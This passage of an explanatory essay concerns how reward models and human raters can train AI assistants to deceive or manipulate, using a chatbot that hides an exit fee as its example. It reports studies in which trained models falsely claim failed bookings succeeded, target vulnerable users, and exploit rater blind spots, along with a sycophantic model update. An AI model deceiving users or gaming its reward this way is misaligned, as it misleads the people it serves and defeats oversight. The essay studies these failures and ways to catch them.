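| 0.1 | 99% |

Real training rarely reaches this ideal, and an assistant can choose among far more than two answers. Still, a small error in the reward model can produce a consistent error in the assistant's behavior.

### How developers define the words

Developers also write their own definitions, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic both cover Nina's case. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant not to mislead users, whether through intentional falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. They also forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and count selective emphasis as a way of steering. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes deception as an attempt to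 create false beliefs that a person hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. Technically true statements and selective emphasis can both be deceptive in this sense. The constitution describes manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency.

The two definitions of improper influence could lead to different judgments of Nina's chatbot. If the energy supplier told the chatbot to promote fixed tariffs, a literal-minded judge might decide that the agenda is the supplier's and that the chatbot has none "of its own". The ban on withholding information would still apply. Anthropic's wording doesn't depend on whose agenda it is, but a judge applying it has to decide which means are illegitimate. The remark that many customers have switched, for example, could be useful evidence about the tariff or an appeal to Nina's wish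 to fit in.

The Model Spec also counts deliberate withholding as a form of lying ("lying by omission"). Many people use the word more narrowly, as Viebahn and colleagues found with true but misleading remarks. Raters who apply OpenAI's definition correctly will therefore sometimes use "lie" for answers that they wouldn't call lies in everyday speech. Both companies' definitions also refer to what the assistant is attempting or doing deliberately, which raters can't see directly in a conversation.

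### How AI judges read the rules

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers and picks the one that better follows a written principle, drawn at random from a list. These choices train the reward model, so the language model's interpretation of the principle affects what the reward model learns. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in. It later let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

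To see how often model judges disagree, He and colleagues adapted 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. Five open models judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. For 20 principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share exceeded 85% for two of these, one about recognising a right to equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit.

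The judges are probably less erratic than these numbers suggest. If each of five judges independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, at least one would still dissent in about half of all cases. He and colleagues also changed the form of the principles. Under the originals, for example, a judge chooses which of two answers does more to support equality, while under the adapted versions an answer must support it. It is hard to say whether a reply about a spreadsheet formula meets that requirement. Judges who compare two answers, as they do in Constitutional AI, might agree more often.

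Courts face the same problem, and He and colleagues borrowed twelve reading strategies from American law. A narrow reading keeps to the words of a rule, while a broad one follows its purpose. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most read some principles narrowly, including one about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. The researchers then told all the model judges to use the same strategy on the five principles that had caused the most disagreement. On all five, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no strategy, but how much a strategy helped depended on the principle.

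A narrow reader of the rubric for Nina's chatbot would pass the steering answer, because it contains no lie, threat, guilt trip, flattery or false urgency. A broad reader might fail it, since the list is meant to protect her choice. Another of the twelve strategies, the omitted-case canon, tells judges not to add anything the text omits. It was among the strategies furthest from how the models judged by default. An AI judge might therefore catch a tactic that the rubric's writers forgot, but it might also penalise things they left out on purpose.

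He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. They had one model play twelve readers, each with a different strategy, and looked for wordings on which the readers agreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve agree, 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split six to six. One principle required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing this to "must not promote or condone" cut average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

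The new wording is easier to apply partly because it requires less. A factual summary of the Roman slave trade, for example, neither promotes nor opposes slavery. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that consistent judgments can still depart from what the rule's writers intended. If a rule against manipulation said only that an answer "must not contain a false statement", judges would agree on almost every case, but they would all approve the answer that hides Nina's exit fee.

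Human choices can also depart from written principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers followed each principle better. They applied this to Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons and picked out the pairs in which at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it. Human raters had chosen the other answer in 28.9% of these pairs, and in 14.4% of such pairs in a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

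Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had never seen the 21 principles and had mostly used their own idea of harm. A single principle is enough to make a "consensus" if the other 20 are neutral, and GPT-4o's reading of that principle may be wrong. Some of the 28.9% are surely careless clicks, but others may reflect part of what people mean by harm that the principles miss. To tell them apart, someone would have to show the raters the principle and ask whether they still prefer the answer they chose.

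### What trained reward models value

A developer can check a reward model by comparing its priorities with those of the people who labelled its training data. Buyl and colleagues did this with the 15% to 20% of pairs on which principles conflict. They gave each principle a rating, like a chess player's, based on how often an annotator sides with it when it conflicts with another principle. In the harmlessness data, human raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful or obedient.

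The researchers then measured the percentage of pairs of principles that two annotators put in a different order. Identical orders score 0%, and unrelated ones would score about 50%. Two reward models trained on the human choices differed from the human order by 14.3% and 20.5%, so they had learned most of that order. The language models trained with those reward models differed from it by 71.2% and 43.9%, which was no better than before that training (69.0% and 39.1%).

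This suggests that a reward model can learn human priorities without passing them on to the assistant. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers asked each language model which of two answers was better and didn't examine the answers it wrote. A model can learn to write acceptable answers without learning to judge those written by others. Even before this training, one of the two models chose the answer that went against the principles in about two-thirds of the clear cases, so it may be a poor judge.

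Buyl and colleagues could test only the principles they had chosen. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided such a choice in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model works with, and these vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

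Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. One ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" at the top and slurs and words for rape and murder at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" first and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. It also scored "homosexuals" lower than almost anything else in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups often appear in the answers that raters reject during harmlessness training, so a reward model learns to give the word itself a low score. They didn't trace this in the training data. If they are right, the raters may have had a sound concept of harm, but the reward model learned a shortcut that penalizes mentions of gay people, which an assistant could avoid by never mentioning them.

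The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where more than 12,000 people had ranked things, people and ideas by choosing between pairs. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, meaning they ordered about 64% of pairs the same way. Two reward models agreed on about 77% of pairs. The models on average ranked the universe 320th and "Black people" about 6,600th, while the website's users ranked them first and about 200th. The exact ranks don't mean much, because the users aren't a representative sample and reward models rarely have to score one-word answers. But the low agreement between reward models is a reason not to treat them as interchangeable.

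The wording of the question mattered too. When it asked for the greatest or best thing, the models' scores mostly separated pleasant words from one another more sharply than unpleasant ones. When it asked for the *worst* thing, half of the models showed the opposite pattern. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for pleasantness. Christian and colleagues think that asking raters which answer is better may leave a reward model unable to distinguish bad answers from one another as finely as a safety model needs to. Asking which is more harmful, as Bai and colleagues did, might help, but Christian and colleagues didn't compare reward models trained on the two questions.

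Other researchers look for the priorities in the training data before anyone trains a reward model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses Constitutional AI by deriving written principles from people's choices, then uses AI annotators to evaluate those principles. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that describes each answer with a few features from a large set. People can describe many of these features in words, such as "makes a joke", and a statistical model shows which ones predict the raters' choices.

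A few features accounted for most of what could be predicted in seven datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* also reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets. One such concept is whether an answer has several paragraphs with headers. A reward model trained on judgments meant to be about harm or helpfulness may therefore learn a good deal about layout.

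The same feature can also count for or against an answer, depending on who is choosing. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users like jokes and informality, while the raters in Bai and colleagues' dataset dislike them. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. This suggests that correcting labels can change what a model learns, but the researchers already knew how to recognise the harm in the answers they relabelled.

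Movva and colleagues also distinguish between the preferences a dataset *can* measure and those its raters express. If the two answers in every pair mention the same facts, raters' choices can't show that they care about omissions. Before collecting labels for Nina's chatbot, the developer should check that some pairs differ in what they leave out.

### When raters can't see the deception

Even a rater with the right concept and the right rubric can reward deception that she doesn't notice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which an AI system was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The people judging it knew what grasping is, but they saw the hand only on video. Sometimes the hand was just in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, so they gave the system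 a good mark.

Lang and Forré propose that developers interpret feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. They model a rater's score as a sum over features, with each feature's value to her multiplied by how strongly she believes it is present. Suppose a rater gives a clear explanation a value of +1 and the hiding of relevant facts a value of −2. The steering answer to Nina has both features, so its score by the rater's own values should be −1. But she doesn't know about the exit fee, so she gives it +1.

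A developer who knows what she believed won't mistake her +1 for approval of hidden fees, but still can't tell from it how much she minds them. For that, she has to judge at least one answer in which she can see the omission. If she gives that answer −1, the developer can work out both values from the two scores. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that raters believe they see span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations that can occur.

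The theory assumes that the developer knows which features matter to raters and what raters believe about each answer. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify these exactly. They show that a rougher model can work as well under certain conditions, and suggest building one from the internal features of a large language model, but they haven't tried this.

Without such a correction, training on user ratings can teach a model to deceive users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds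 of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

In another setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Some gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in, and the chatbot learned to do so. Nothing was hidden from users, who could read every word. But the training included no definition of "manipulative". A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer, and someone can like an answer *because* it manipulates them.

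Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to identify them from clues in their background and encourage them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would probably see at most two vulnerable users. Standard tests often showed no increase in toxicity or flattery.

These users were language models following instructions, and the researchers had described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to spot than real people would be. The experiments therefore show that such targeting is possible but not how common it would be. OpenAI has since seen a milder form of the problem with real users, and in April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. It later said that the update had added a reward based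 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### Whether the concept survives the pressure

Training also produces answers that no rater has judged. Christian and colleagues searched for short strings of tokens that one of their reward models would score highly. Many of the strings they found were ungrammatical, and emojis were common. No rater had endorsed such answers. The reward model was extending what it had learned to answers unlike those in its training data, and the search found cases where this worked badly. Training an assistant to score highly on a reward model can lead it to such cases too. The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes gibberish less likely, so a more realistic example is a fluent answer that omits an exit fee.

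Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that people may have no clear concept of manipulation for a reward model to learn, in which case more data may not help. On his account, people explain an action by tracing it back to somebody's free will, which they treat as uncaused. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. Whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also depends on whether they like it.

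But people's decisions do have causes, including what others say to them. Giving Nina the forecast and hiding it both change what she wants. According to Byrnes, the better an AI system can predict people, the less it will use the idea of an uncaused will, and an idea that plays no part in its planning can't restrain it. He compares this to an engineer who plots routes to the moon by day and sees the moon follow her home at night, an illusion that doesn't affect her calculations. Alternatively, the system might keep the idea and, as people often do, describe its own manipulation as helpful advice.

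Byrnes considers several ways to draw the line more precisely. A system could leave people wanting what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but then it couldn't safely tell them anything important. It could give information without regard to what they conclude, but a good teacher has to care whether a pupil understands. It could try to move people towards the conclusions they would reach themselves after ideal reflection, an idea close to endorsed meaning. Byrnes thinks this deserves consideration, but he doesn't know what training would produce a system with that goal. A system that learns from people's overall sense of which conversations are good may also slowly change that sense.

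One reader replied that intelligent systems probably split problems into parts and give each to a separate process. If these processes kept hijacking one another, the system would get nothing done. Any capable system would therefore need some working notion of non-manipulation, and perhaps there is a natural one for people to discover. The reader admitted that this gives little idea of what that notion would be. Byrnes answered that human minds don't contain such separate parts and stay on task by keeping the larger goal in mind.

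Byrnes is writing about future systems with motivations modelled on the human brain, and he explicitly excludes language models. A reward model for a chatbot can also be useful without a theory of free will. People apply "lie" quite consistently even though many would define it wrongly, and a rater can check whether an answer omits an exit fee without deciding whether Nina's will is uncaused. His argument has more force against the general instruction "don't manipulate people". People's verdicts on familiar cases will be a weaker guide to a system's methods of influence the further those methods are from anything people have encountered.

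### Catching what the first round missed

One response to these problems is to look for the reward model's failures before the assistant learns to exploit them. The developer can search for *adversarial examples*, here answers that the reward model scores highly but people condemn after reading them carefully, and add people's verdicts to the training data. For Nina's chatbot, the developer could ask a language model to write the most persuasive answers it can without using any tactic in the codebook. Some of those answers would almost certainly rely on a selective choice of facts.

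This works only for failures that someone can recognise. Williams and colleagues used language models as judges to filter out problematic conversations before each round of training. The filtering helped in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler manipulation that the judges let through. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the assistant's results on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. A developer should therefore keep some human checks out of training entirely, because a good result on a check used in training may show only that the assistant has learned to pass it.

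After each round of training, the developer could also ask the people who supplied the original lists to read a sample of the assistant's new answers and say what, if anything, is wrong with them. People who never thought of selective facts when they heard the word "manipulation" may object at once when they see the two answers to Nina side by side. The developer could then add these objections to the codebook as the assistant's behaviour changes. But if Byrnes is right that a system can gradually shift what people find acceptable, regular users may stop objecting. The developer could check for this by showing earlier answers to new people who rarely use the chatbot and comparing their verdicts with the original ones.

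Better-informed raters would deal with hidden deception more directly. In the booking experiment, a rater who could read the tool's error message would know that the assistant had lied. For Nina's chatbot, raters would need a sheet with the tariff's full terms and the price forecast. Suppose 80% of raters with the sheet choose the balanced answer, compared with 38% of those without it. If one label in ten comes from an informed rater, the balanced answer still wins only about 42% of the comparisons, and the reward model will still favour steering. The balanced answer wins most comparisons only when informed raters supply more than about 29% of the labels.

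The developer could do better by using only informed labels for such questions, or by giving them more weight. Either would take more work, because someone has to write a sheet for every topic and decide which facts belong on it. Whoever writes the sheet could forget the exit fee, just as the people who made the lists forgot selective facts. It would be safer to have someone else compile it, such as a consumer adviser who knows what customers complain about after they switch.
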